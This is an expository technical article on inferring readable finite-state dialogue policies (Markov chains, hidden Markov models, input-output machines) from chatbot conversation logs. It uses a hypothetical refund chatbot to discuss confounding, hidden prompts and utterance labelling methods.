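# Inducing interpretable finite-state dialogue policies from conversation logs

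## Policies, state machines and conversation logs

A dialogue policy is the rule a chatbot uses to pick its next move from the conversation so far. In some chatbots, a programmer wrote the rule as a flowchart or a list of conditions, which anyone with access to the code can read. In a chatbot that runs on a neural network, training spreads the rule across a very large number of numerical weights, and the most readable evidence of it is the log of the chatbot's past conversations. Inducing a finite-state policy from these logs means sorting the turns into a few kinds, finding a small set of states that the conversations pass through, and estimating how the chatbot moves between them. Here, "interpretable" means only that a person can read the resulting diagram or table.

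A hypothetical shop uses a chatbot to handle refunds. The chatbot asks the customer for an order number and checks the order. It then approves the refund, refuses it, offers store credit, or escalates (hands the conversation to a person). It runs on a language model with a page of instructions from the shop, so its code contains no diagram of these steps. The shop has logs of thousands of conversations and wants to know what the chatbot actually does.

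### Logs, turns and labels

A conversation log records past conversations between users and a chatbot or human agent, turn by turn. *Conversation and its Structure* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a draft textbook chapter, defines a turn as a single contribution from one speaker. A turn can be one word or several sentences, and "I'd like my money back for these shoes" is one example. Service chatbots also act without speaking, so *WISE-Flow* (2026), a system that learns procedures from such logs, records the sequence of dialogue, calls to software tools, and responses from the surrounding software. The refund chatbot's order check therefore belongs in the log, even though the customer never sees it.

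Customers say the same thing in many different ways. Labeling replaces their wording with a symbol from a finite set, in which each symbol stands for a kind of message or action. For example, "it's 789012" and "order no. 789012, thanks" both become GIVE-ORDER-NUMBER.

The classic label is the dialogue act, which marks an utterance's function in the conversation, such as asking, confirming or apologising. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Stolcke, Ries and colleagues, 2000) applied 42 such labels to 1,155 telephone conversations between strangers. Plain statements made up 36% of the utterances, and "uh-huh" and similar responses another 19%. The eight linguistics students who did the labelling agreed with one another 84% of the time, so even careful human labelling contains some noise.

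That label set would be close to useless for the refund chatbot. "I've refunded your order" and "this order is past the return window" would probably both be labelled STATEMENT, and the shop cares about the difference. Labels for task-based systems therefore tend to include content too. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of a restaurant system, "I'd like an Italian somewhere near the museum" becomes *inform(food = Italian, near = museum)*.

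### Policy and state

The history $h$ is everything in the conversation before the chatbot's next move, $a$. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on experiments with AI conversation partners, defines a conversational policy over this history. A deterministic policy fixes one move for each history, while a stochastic policy assigns each possible move a probability, $\pi(a \mid h)$. If $\pi(\text{approve} \mid h) = 0.7$, the refund chatbot would approve about seven times in ten if it faced exactly the same conversation many times.

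Long histories almost never repeat, so the policy instead uses a dialogue state, which is a discrete summary $s = f(h)$ of the conversation so far, such as "order checked, outside the return window, credit not yet offered". The policy then takes the form $\pi(a \mid s)$, with one short row of probabilities for each state.

The substitution is exact only when

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid f(h)) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ and move } a,$$

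that is, when any two conversations in the same state give the chatbot the same odds on every move. Suppose two customers have the same late order, and one of them has been threatening a bad review for six turns. If the threats raise the chance of approval, a state that records only the order has lost something. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* calls the existence of such a low-dimensional state a strong assumption for conversation, and adds that observing it would be harder still.

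### Four kinds of machine

A finite-state machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, and labelled arrows between states. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) fits a version to recorded runs of language-model agents in which a state and a label together determine at most one next state. In the refund machine, an arrow labelled APPROVE leads from "order checked" to "refund approved", and no arrow labelled GREET leaves "order checked". Such a machine records which steps can follow which, but not how often they do.

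A Markov chain supplies the frequencies. Its transition table holds the numbers

$$T_{ij} = P(s_{t+1} = j \mid s_t = i),$$

and each row adds up to one. From "order checked" the refund chatbot's conversations might go to approval with probability 0.55, refusal 0.20, store credit 0.15 and escalation 0.10. The formula contains the first-order assumption: the next state depends on the present state and not on how the conversation reached it. So a customer who arrives at "order checked" after a long quarrel has the same 0.55 as one who arrives in two turns. One can check this against data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to the runs of language-model agents, compares the ordinary chain with one that also remembers the previous state, and keeps the simpler one unless the extra memory improves the fit by enough to pay for its extra parameters.

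In a hidden Markov model, the states still follow a transition table but are not observed. Each state produces observable text or labels with certain probabilities, and an algorithm infers the states from this output. A hidden "dispute" state in the refund logs might produce complaints, demands for a manager and offers of credit, even though the word "dispute" never appears in the logs. Stolcke and colleagues applied hidden Markov models to telephone conversations.

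The input-output machine separates the two speakers. Its next state depends on the present state and on what the user has just said, and its output is the chatbot's move. From "credit offered", the input "fine, I'll take it" leads to a state whose output is a voucher, while "no, I want cash" leads to one whose output is a refusal or a handover. Madan, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models*, give a probabilistic version. With $x_i$ for the user's turn, $y_i$ for the reply and $z_i$ for a state numbered 1 to $K$,

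$$p(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i} p(z_i \mid z_{i-1}, x_i)\, p(y_i \mid z_i).$$

The first factor updates the state and the second picks the reply. This is the closest of the four in form to a policy, because a plain Markov chain over whole conversations mixes the chatbot's behavior with its customers' behavior.

### States by design, and states nobody designed

For decades, designers built the state machine before any conversations took place. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the standard commercial design to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977. A designer lists the facts that the task requires, called slots, such as the two cities, date and time of a flight. The dialogue state consists of the slots filled so far and the user's latest dialogue act. The early commercial policy was to ask questions until every slot was full, then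 query the database and report the result. More careful systems also handled misheard speech by comparing the speech recogniser's confidence with three thresholds. They rejected the input below the first threshold, asked "is that correct?" between the first and second, confirmed in passing between the second and third, and didn't confirm at all above the third. By around 2010, phone assistants such as Apple's Siri were using this design.

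A refund chatbot of this type would have slots for the order number and the reason for return. If it escalated the wrong customers, an engineer could find and change the branch responsible. But people have to define the states for each new task.

End-to-end neural chatbots dropped the hand-made states. In the encoder-decoder systems of the 2010s, as Madan and colleagues describe them, one network compresses the conversation so far into a vector of continuous numbers, and another generates the reply from it. The vector serves as the state, but its numbers have no labels, and it is hard to tell from them how the system interpreted the conversation or why it replied as it did. Chatbots built on present-day language models are even further from having a list of states. The model processes its instructions and the text of the conversation again at each turn, so the closest equivalent to a dialogue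 state is the whole text context, which differs in practically every conversation.

### NJFun

In some systems, designers chose the states by hand but used data to choose the moves. One was NJFun, an experimental AT&T telephone service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002; online copy 2011) describes it in unusual detail.

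NJFun needed three facts from the caller: an activity, a place and a time of day. Because speech recognition was unreliable, the system had to choose throughout a call whether to ask an open question or a narrow one, and whether to confirm what it had heard or move on. The designers summarised the conversation in seven features. The state 1 2 2 1 0 0 1 means that the system has greeted the caller, is working on the second fact (the place), has high confidence in what it heard, has a value, has not yet asked for it separately, last listened with an unrestricted grammar, and has had no trouble earlier in the call. In one sample dialogue, NJFun was in this state when it asked, "Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?"

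Only 62 combinations of the features can occur. In 42 of them the designers saw two sensible moves, which makes $2^{42}$ possible policies, more than four trillion. To choose among them they had NJFun pick at random in each of those 42 states while 54 AT&T employees called it with set tasks, and then they counted. Over 311 complete dialogues,

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{\text{times NJFun was in } s,\ \text{took } a \text{ and arrived in } s'}{\text{times NJFun was in } s \text{ and took } a}.$$

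A dialogue earned +1 if the final database query matched the caller's task exactly and −1 otherwise. From these numbers a standard algorithm computes the value of each move in each state,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the expected immediate reward and $\gamma$, which Singh and colleagues set to 1, can discount later rewards. The best policy takes the move with the highest $Q$. It opened with "How may I help you?", generally fell back to narrower questions when it had to ask again, and confirmed mainly when recognition confidence was low.

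With 21 new callers and 124 dialogues, the share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64%, just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.059). The improvement came entirely from later tasks, when callers had got used to the system. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the third to sixth tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though that drop could be chance. Callers' own ratings did not change significantly.

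Singh and colleagues kept the state space small on purpose. They left out potentially useful information, such as the average recognition score over the call, because each added feature splits the same 311 dialogues among more states and leaves fewer observations per state. They regarded choosing the features as a job for a skilled designer. The probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ model how callers responded to a given system move, not how NJFun chose its moves. During data collection, NJFun chose between two actions at random with equal probability in the open states.

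### Building a chatbot and inspecting one

NJFun's designers wanted to improve their dialogue system. Much of the later work on extracting structure from logs is likewise done to build systems, using a dialogue flow extracted from past conversations to run a new one.

*Turning Conversations into Workflows* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers cases very like the refund chatbot. The team, at Salesforce, used language models to extract written procedures from customer-service conversations, including return rules that vary with membership level (guests get 30 days, gold members have no limit). Before extraction, they selected the conversations closest to the common pattern for each type of request, to exclude noise and agents who had strayed from the rules. They judged a procedure by giving it to a service bot, having the bot talk to simulated customers, and checking whether each case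 ended correctly.

That filter is sensible for someone building a chatbot, who doesn't want to copy mistakes, but for someone inspecting one it would remove the evidence they need. If the refund chatbot approves late returns in the few conversations where the customer mentions a lawyer, those are the conversations the shop most needs to see.

The recent work closest to NJFun also builds a system, in this case for tool-using language-model agents. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) map logged conversations to discrete states, count outcomes, and compute the best action for each state. A small program then takes those actions without calling the language model. On a benchmark of simulated telephone-support cases, the open model Qwen3.8-27B went from solving 29% of tasks to 96%, with 93% fewer model calls. The program without a language model solved 79%.

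A handful of facts can be enough to decide well in a bounded task, at least when other language models play the customers. The language model's own decisions may still depend on other things. Vatsa and Eiers set out to replace those decisions, which were often poor. Without the solved policy, Qwen3.8-27B failed mostly by handing customers to a human while there were still checks to try. A table of that policy would therefore mislead readers about what the unaided model does.

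Work aimed at inspection starts from a system that already exists. Cho and colleagues recovered machines of 7 to 43 states from twelve public collections of agent runs, including failed ones. These were again mostly runs of tool-using agents, not chatbots in the narrow sense. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, see a gap in research on explicit models of the agent itself, and distinguish such models from the tips and "skills" that other projects distil from logs to guide future agents. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) examines the network itself, seeking a compact description of a trained controller's policy that people can interpret and verify mathematically. Its proofs apply to the extracted machine, and to the network only under additional conditions.

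Papers often discuss the two aims in the same paragraph, and sometimes use one diagram for both. *Dialog2Flow* (Burdisso, Madikeri and Motlicek, 2024) lists system design, discourse analysis, training human agents and making language models more transparent as uses for an automatically extracted flow. Some of its flows come from recorded calls between people, so there is no chatbot against which to check the diagram's accuracy. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues distinguish the two aims but use their state machines both to explain one agent and to coach weaker models.

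The two aims set different standards. A state machine built to run a chatbot is good if the chatbot serves customers well, whatever the source conversations looked like. A machine built to inspect a policy that someone else trained has to match that policy, including its flaws, on conversations that weren't used to build the machine. When can a few states and a table of probabilities match a network that reads the entire conversation before every move?

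## What a transition table reveals about a policy

Even when the states are well chosen, a transition table mixes the chatbot's behavior with its customers'. Chatbots with different policies can therefore have the same table, and a chatbot's table can change from one month to the next even if its policy doesn't.

### Three factors in one number

Write $s$ for the present state, $u$ for what the user says next, $a$ for the chatbot's move and $s'$ for the state that follows. These come in a fixed order, so the probability of one particular step is the probability of $u$, times that of $a$ after $u$, times that of $s'$ after both. The table doesn't record $u$ or $a$, so each entry adds up all the ways of getting from $s$ to $s'$:

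$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_{u}\sum_{a} P(u \mid s)\;\pi(a \mid s,u)\;P(s' \mid s,u,a).$$

The first factor describes what customers tend to say at this point. The second is the policy, with the user's latest input written separately from the state. The third describes what happens after the chatbot's move. If each state is named after the chatbot's last move, this factor is always 1 or 0, because APPROVE always leads to "refund approved". If the payment service sometimes rejects a refund and sends the conversation back a step, the table also includes the service's failure rate.

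With tool-using agents, someone has to decide where the second factor ends and the third begins. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, places the boundary at the model's output and counts everything beyond it as environment, including the harness (the tools, prompts and task set-up within which the model runs). By that convention, a line of the shop's code that blocks refunds above $500 belongs to the third factor. A shop auditing the whole service would more sensibly count that code as part of the policy.

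*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes how to learn a model of a machine from its inputs and outputs, and calls the rule that picks the inputs a scheduler. The refund chatbot's customers are its scheduler. A machine together with a scheduler gives a Markov chain, and the same machine with a different scheduler generally gives a different chain.

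### The return window

Take a simpler refund chatbot that never escalates. It asks when the order arrived, and the customer's answer puts the order inside or outside the return window. The chatbot approves every order inside the window. Outside it, the chatbot refuses 90% and offers store credit to 10%. If a share $w$ of customers are inside the window, the row for the state "date asked" is

$$P(\text{approve}) = w, \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = 0.9\,(1-w), \qquad P(\text{credit}) = 0.1\,(1-w).$$

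| Customers inside the window | Approve | Refuse | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The second row might come from January, when people return Christmas presents late. The policy hasn't changed, but a manager comparing the two months would see refusals triple and might well suspect that someone had tightened the rules.

A row can also stay the same when the policy changes. Suppose that 40% of January's customers are inside the window, and that a model update has made the chatbot approve two thirds of late orders, refuse 30% and offer credit to the rest. The row is still 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, as in December, although the chatbot has become far more generous.

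Suppose a second chatbot ignores the date and answers at random, approving with probability 0.80, refusing with 0.18 and offering credit with 0.02. When 80% of customers are inside the window, its row is identical to the first chatbot's. More logs won't help tell the chatbots apart by their rows, because the true probabilities are equal. If customers arrive independently, the two chatbots also produce the same sequences of states with the same frequencies, so no test based only on those sequences can distinguish them.

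That limits what a good statistical fit can show. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a refund agent as its motivating case and tests its fitted chains in a simulation of seven agent frameworks. On held-out runs, the chains predicted the share that succeed within a given number of steps with a maximum error of 0.053. Such chains are the right kind of model for forecasting success when the mix of customers stays the same, but the paper explicitly does not claim to recover every hidden state of the agent or its environment. Treating a chain as the agent's decision rule requires more than accurate forecasts.

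Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) charts how often one tool call follows another, with separate charts for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and other models. Each chart pools ten worlds and includes only states with at least 20 visits. But the agents respond to one another, so changing the model changes both the messages an agent receives and how it reacts to them. Either change could cause a difference between two charts.

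### Splitting the table by input

The remedy for the refund example is to count separately for each kind of input.

| Chatbot | Order inside the window | Order outside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the window | approve 1.00 | refuse 0.90, credit 0.10 |
| Ignores the window | approve 0.80, refuse 0.18, credit 0.02 | approve 0.80, refuse 0.18, credit 0.02 |

The difference is now easy to see, and ten late orders are enough to detect it. The chance that the second chatbot would approve none of them is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million.

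An input-output machine has this split built in. Bengio and Frasconi introduced the hidden Markov version in the 1990s in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*. In their model, the input can affect the output both directly and through the state, while in Madan and colleagues' version, the Latent State Tracking Network, it can do so only through the state. *The Generalized Cascade Click Model* (2021), which applies input-output models to clicks on search results, states formally that the inputs depend on nothing else in the model. This helps someone inspecting a chatbot because the factor $P(u \mid s)$ drops out, so a January rush changes how often each part of the table applies but not the numbers in it. The shop can later combine the table with any customer mix to predict the overall refusal rate.

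Bengio and Frasconi tested their model on seven small artificial languages, training it to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones. On four of the languages, every run that fitted the training strings also classified all 8,191 test strings correctly, and the learned model behaved exactly like the smallest correct finite-state machine. However, on two of those four languages, only one run in ten fitted the training strings.

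The early evidence from real dialogue systems looks less encouraging. Cuayáhuitl, Renals and colleagues (2005), in *Human-Computer Dialogue Simulation Using Hidden Markov Models*, modelled six spoken travel-information systems in three ways. The first model ignored the user's reply when choosing the system's next turn. In the second, the reply influenced the next turn, and in the third, it also influenced the system's intended action within that turn. The models that used the reply came only slightly closer to real dialogues, and none of the three was realistic. For example, one simulated system offered a return flight without having asked for a return date.

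However, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues measured realism with a score that used plain hidden Markov models to compare only the system's turns and intentions. Under such a score, the chatbot that ignores the return window would be a perfect match for the one that follows it. The small gain is therefore weak evidence against conditioning on input.

*Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026), a dataset of spoken information-seeking dialogues, plans its conversations with a separate transition table for each speaker. The user table gives the user's next act based on their previous one, and the system table gives the system's response to the user's current act. The system table is a small, readable policy. The user table is a cruder approximation because it leaves out the system's reply, and real customers react differently to a refund than to a refusal.

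The same split can give a model of the customers instead of the chatbot, by conditioning on the chatbot's moves rather than the customers' inputs, as in NJFun's model of its callers. *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models* uses one set of equations for both cases, in which $u$ can stand for an input or an action.

Either model needs data for every condition. The method of Mao and colleagues assumes that each input recurs indefinitely, but real logs hold only what customers said, and some behavior is too rare to appear in them. An inspector who can talk to the chatbot can ask about a late order instead of waiting for one to appear in the logs. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019) describes a method that chooses its own inputs. With about the same amount of data, it produced more accurate models than Mao and colleagues' algorithm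 did from a sample it was given.

### When the deciding fact is not in the log

Suppose that the customer gives only an order number. The chatbot looks up the delivery date in the shop's database, and the log keeps only the text of the chat. Inside and outside the window, customers now say the same kind of thing, so splitting by input achieves nothing. With $x$ for the unrecorded fact and $h$ for the recorded history, the log shows only

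$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h, x).$$

The approval rate of 0.80 is a correct average, but no individual customer has a 0.80 chance of approval. As in the return-window example, the rate combines different cases, but this time the log can't be used to separate them.

The fact must be one the chatbot saw. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), the true state of an agent's surroundings includes database contents and user preferences, which the agent learns about only through messages and tool outputs. If the chatbot never looked up the delivery date and nobody mentioned it, the date can't have affected the decision. A problem arises when the chatbot had information that the log lacks. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who can hear car horns that a silent video recording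 doesn't capture. Such gaps are common. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that even automated policies at technology firms depend on features that nobody logs.

How much can the shop still work out? Say it knows from warehouse records that 80% of orders were inside the window, but can't match orders to conversations. If $p$ is the approval rate inside the window and $q$ the rate outside it, then

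$$0.8p + 0.2q = 0.8.$$

So $p$ is between 0.75 and 1, but $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, which means we can't tell from the log how the chatbot treats late customers. Data from a second month can determine both values. If 40% of that month's orders were inside the window and the approval rate was 0.40, then $0.4p + 0.6q = 0.4$, and the two equations together give $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. This works only if the chatbot's policy stayed the same and nothing else relevant changed between the two months, which we can't confirm from the chat log alone.

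Predicting what would happen if the chatbot acted differently is harder still. A confounder, which is a fact that influences both the chatbot's move and the outcome, can make a move look better or worse than it is. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, simulated a recommender with two items. One appealed moderately to everyone. The other appealed strongly to a minority, and the recommender showed it mostly to them. Without a record of who belonged to which group, a standard estimate wrongly ranked the minority item as the better one to show everybody, even with two million simulated recommendations. It ranked the items correctly only when the original recommendations were close to random.

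Jeunen and London also prove that the usual data checks can't catch this. The checks compare the logged frequency of each action with the probability attributed to the policy, so they pass automatically when an analyst has estimated that probability from the same frequencies. The refund shop's chatbot offered store credit only to late customers, who may have expected nothing. If the shop noticed that customers offered credit seldom complain and began offering it to everyone, it could be making the same mistake.

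*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states that without extra causal assumptions or information, the recorded data do not generally determine the effect of an action. Namkoong and colleagues assume a limit on how strongly the hidden fact can shift a decision, then calculate the best and worst cases. Their bounds are informative when the hidden fact affects a single decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a sepsis patient arrives at hospital. If it can affect every decision, even a small influence can produce an error that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

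A hidden prompt belongs to this second, worse case, since it can affect every turn. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a matching set-up, $a_t = \pi(s_t, c)$, in which the context $c$ stays fixed for a whole episode. Suppose the shop secretly runs two versions of its instructions, each in half of its conversations. The chatbot approves 90% of late returns under the lenient version and 10% under the strict one, and within each version every decision is independent of the last. The combined log shows an approval rate of 50%. Among customers who ask to return two late items in one conversation, those who get the first approved have an 82% chance with the second, and those refused the first time have an 18% chance. A machine fitted to this log would need a "generous" state and a "strict" state. These states would reflect only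 a difference of one line in the prompt, but a reader would naturally conclude that the chatbot takes its earlier decision into account.

The earlier moves at least carry information about the prompt. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that an imitator that uses the history and can practise in the real environment can eventually match the average performance of an expert who knew the context. This works only if the history reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable. Methods that learned only from recordings struggled.

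If run as a chatbot, the fitted machine would also make the error that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls a delusion, which is treating its own actions as evidence about the task. In a shop where the strict rules now apply, one chance approval by the machine would raise the probability of a second approval to 82%.

The simplest fix is to log the missing fact. If the log includes the result of each database check and the version of the prompt, both become inputs. Later processing can still discard them. Madan and colleagues, for example, replaced every database entry in their dialogues with a placeholder, so "Japanese" became "first cuisine mentioned". That was reasonable for their purpose, but doing the same to delivery dates would erase the refund chatbot's reason for refusing.

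### Logs of conversations between people

When both speakers in a log are people, the second factor of the transition table describes the human agents' behavior. In *Unsupervised Dialog Structure Learning*, Shi, Zhao and Yu (2019) aim to extract structure from human conversations for use in designing dialogue systems. One of their datasets contains 676 restaurant-search conversations in which, according to Madan and colleagues, people recruited online played the system. A table from these conversations describes how those people handled the task, not the policy of any chatbot, even one later trained on the same text.

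Shi and colleagues also assign each user utterance and its reply to a single state, so a reader cannot separate the two speakers in the finished table. This matters little for their purpose, since they use the table as a target, rewarding a new system for following a similar flow.

Human logs usually pool many agents too, and an agent's habits act like a hidden prompt that stays fixed for the conversation. If half the shop's staff always waive the return window and the other half never do, the table shows a 50% approval rate for late returns, which matches no individual agent. People also act on information missing from the logs. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of doctors, whose treatment decisions draw on bedside observations and discussions that never enter the electronic record.

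## Turning utterances into a finite set of labels

Researchers build a transition table by counting the labels assigned to utterances, so later steps cannot recover anything about an utterance that its label leaves out. The labels come from human annotators, clustering, fixed rules or a language model.

### Labels chosen by people

In dialogue-act annotation, someone writes a list of acts with definitions and examples, and several people independently label the same conversations. Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models*, did this for 33 assessments of patients' memory and reasoning. Three doctoral students assigned one of 56 acts to each of 8,250 utterances, using the turns before and after it as context. A label was kept if at least two students chose it, and a clinical neuropsychologist decided the rest. Arumugam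 and colleagues treat the labels as a consistent application of their scheme, not the only correct reading of each utterance.

A shop with thousands of refund conversations won't want to pay people to label every turn, but a few hundred hand-labelled turns are enough to check a cheaper method.

### Clusters of similar sentences

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a sentence. Similar sentences get vectors that point in similar directions. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then groups nearby vectors, and each sentence is labeled with its group's number. This doesn't require a list of dialogue acts written in advance, but someone still has to choose how many groups to make and work out what each one means, usually by reading a few typical sentences.

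It is difficult to decide which utterances should count as similar. Burdisso and colleagues searched a set of transcribed phone calls for the turns closest to "your phone please". Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose encoder, found requests for phone numbers, but also requests for an ID number and a car number. DSE, an encoder trained to place consecutive turns of a dialogue close together, also returned callers reading out their numbers. Clustering the refund log with an encoder like DSE could put "what's your order number?" and "it's 789012" in the same group, unless each speaker's turns were clustered separately.

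### Dialog2Flow: embeddings trained on actions

Burdisso and colleagues built Dialog2Flow so that turns performing the same action lie close together, whatever their wording. An action is a dialogue act plus the slots it concerns, such as *request phone_number*. They combined twenty collections of task-based dialogues, totalling 3.4 million utterances, and standardised the annotations into 18 acts, 524 slots and 3,982 distinct actions.

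Training uses batches of $N$ pairs of utterances, and both utterances in pair $i$ have the action label $y_i$. Write $\mathbf{z}_i$ for the vector of the first utterance in pair $i$ and $\mathbf{z}_j^+$ for the second utterance in pair $j$. The network learns to reduce

$$\ell_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,\log \frac{e^{\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j^+/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_k^+/\tau}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\delta(y_i,y_j)/\tau'}}{\sum_{k} e^{\delta(y_i,y_k)/\tau'}},$$

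where $\delta$ measures how similar two labels are in meaning, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how sharply the formula distinguishes near from far. The fraction inside the logarithm is the share of utterance $i$'s similarity that goes to utterance $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the share that it ought to get. In the standard version of this loss, $w_{ij}$ is zero whenever the labels differ. Here *request price* and *inform price* attract each other a little, so related actions end up as neighbours.

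To test the embeddings, Burdisso and colleagues averaged five example vectors for each action and assigned every other utterance to the nearest average. The table gives the F1 score, which combines missed and wrong assignments on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column, from a separate test, compares the number of nodes in an extracted flow diagram with the number in a diagram drawn from the true labels.

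| Embedding | F1, same collections as training | F1, SpokenWOZ phone calls | Average error in number of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 33.3 | 35.7 | 52% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 41.1 | 42.5 | 50% |
| DSE | 42.2 | 39.9 | 28% |
| Dialog2Flow | 70.9 | 49.8 | 7% |

The first column overstates Dialog2Flow's advantage because the test utterances, though new, came from the same collections and had the same action labels as its training data. On SpokenWOZ, a set of machine-transcribed calls between people, its lead over the best rival shrinks from 29 points to 7. Burdisso and colleagues attribute this to noisier text. Inconsistent slot names also lowered the scores, since *phone* and *phone_number* counted as different actions.

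The node test is weaker evidence than it looks. Burdisso and colleagues gave the clustering algorithm the true number of actions in each domain, which nobody knows for a new log, and then dropped every group with less than 2% of the utterances. An embedding therefore loses nodes when it produces a few huge groups and many tiny ones, but a diagram with the right number of nodes would score perfectly even if its groups were wrong. The researchers couldn't compare the groups with the true actions directly because, as they acknowledge, the two don't match one to one.

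LaBSE, a general-purpose encoder, did about as well as Dialog2Flow on a different test. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) simulated service conversations in which the chatbot departs from its procedure at a known turn, then compared how well seven encoders ranked the conversations by how early the departure came. With the turn vectors averaged, Dialog2Flow reached a rank correlation of 0.762 and LaBSE 0.759. When they used cluster numbers as labels to find the turn where the departure began, LaBSE scored best overall.

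### Fixed rules over tool calls

Logs of tool-using agents often contain labels already, because each tool call has a name. Cho and colleagues use that name as the label when there is one. Otherwise they look for an action tag, then for a command in a block of code, and if they find neither, they use the speaker's role and the type of message. For one coding agent they also grouped the raw commands into categories such as search, edit and execute. Across their twelve datasets, these rules produced between 6 and 42 labels.

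Such rules take almost no compute to run and always give the same labels for the same log. But they require someone who knows the system, and Cho and colleagues limit their claims to agents with structured tool calls.

For example, the refund chatbot calls the payment tool when it approves a refund, so a rule can label that turn APPROVE. When it refuses, it only writes a message, so the fallback rule would label the refusal "assistant: text", the same label it gives every greeting and apology.

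### Categories proposed by a language model

A language model can label free text without a list prepared in advance. ATLAS, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, does this in three stages:

1. The model reads the steps of all recorded runs in batches and proposes categories. An action category describes what the agent did, optionally with a target. An observation category describes how useful the result was and what it concerned.
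2. Because the batches produce different names for the same thing, the model receives the full list and merges the synonyms.
3. The model reads each run again from start to finish and gives every step a pair of labels from the merged list, one for the action and one for the observation.

For the refund chatbot, a database check that finds a late order might become the pair CHECK(order), DISCOVERY_LATE. The Alergia algorithm then builds a Markov chain from the label sequences.

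Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried ATLAS on a security-testing agent that looks for weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable practice computers. Their chain for one of these computers shows that the agent usually starts by surveying the system and often writes a malformed command after looking up user information. Once the agent has seen the weakness that would let it finish, the agent exploits it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise keeps exploring. A single transcript could show one such detour, but not how common they are.

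This small study covers one agent running on one language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines and at most 20 turns per run. If all 20 runs reached the decision point once, 30% means six runs, and the true rate could plausibly range from about 12% to 54%. Another chain has 57 states built from at most 400 steps, an average of at most about seven steps per state. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced this chain to a seven-state diagram for readers but have not yet tested whether people find such diagrams useful.

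There is some indirect evidence that the labels capture something real. In a second experiment, a much smaller model labelled its own steps as it worked, so a program could track its position in the chain and suggest the next action. The smaller model's successes rose from 1 in 60 runs to 23 in 60. This shows that the labels are good enough to guide another model, but not that they describe the first one accurately.

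### Coarse and fine labels

Suppose the refund chatbot also handles cancellations. A customer who says "yes" after "Shall I cancel the order?" is agreeing to a cancellation, while one who says "yes" after "Anything else?" is asking for more help. Suppose 60% of the yeses in the log answer the first question and 40% answer the second. Suppose also that, in 2% of cases, a fault makes the chatbot cancel the order when the customer only wanted more help.

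| Label for the customer's turn | Cancels the order | Asks for a reason | Asks what the customer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES, for both | 0.578 | 0.030 | 0.392 |
| AGREE-TO-CANCEL | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| WANTS-MORE-HELP | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |

The 0.02 is an obvious error when the labels are separate, but nobody would notice the fault with a single label, because it raises the cancellation figure only from 0.570 to 0.578.

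Better sentence embeddings don't solve this. The encoders in *DIALFORK* embed each turn on its own, so "yes" gets the same vector whatever came before it. Either the labeller needs the previous turn as input, or the dialogue state has to record which question the chatbot asked. Recording the question in the state works only if the two questions have different labels and the state holds more than the latest label. The states in Cho and colleagues' machines hold only the latest label.

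Labels can also be too fine. If they include the order number, a label such as APPROVE-REFUND-789012 occurs only once in the log. Its row in the table has a single entry with probability 1, which looks like a firm rule but only records what happened in one conversation. The label will probably never occur again, so the row doesn't help predict what happens in other conversations.

Less extreme labels have the same problem because the number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of labels. For example, 5,000 conversations with ten transitions each contain 50,000 transitions. With 20 labels, there are 400 possible transitions, each observed 125 times on average. With 2,000 labels, there are four million, and most would never be observed.

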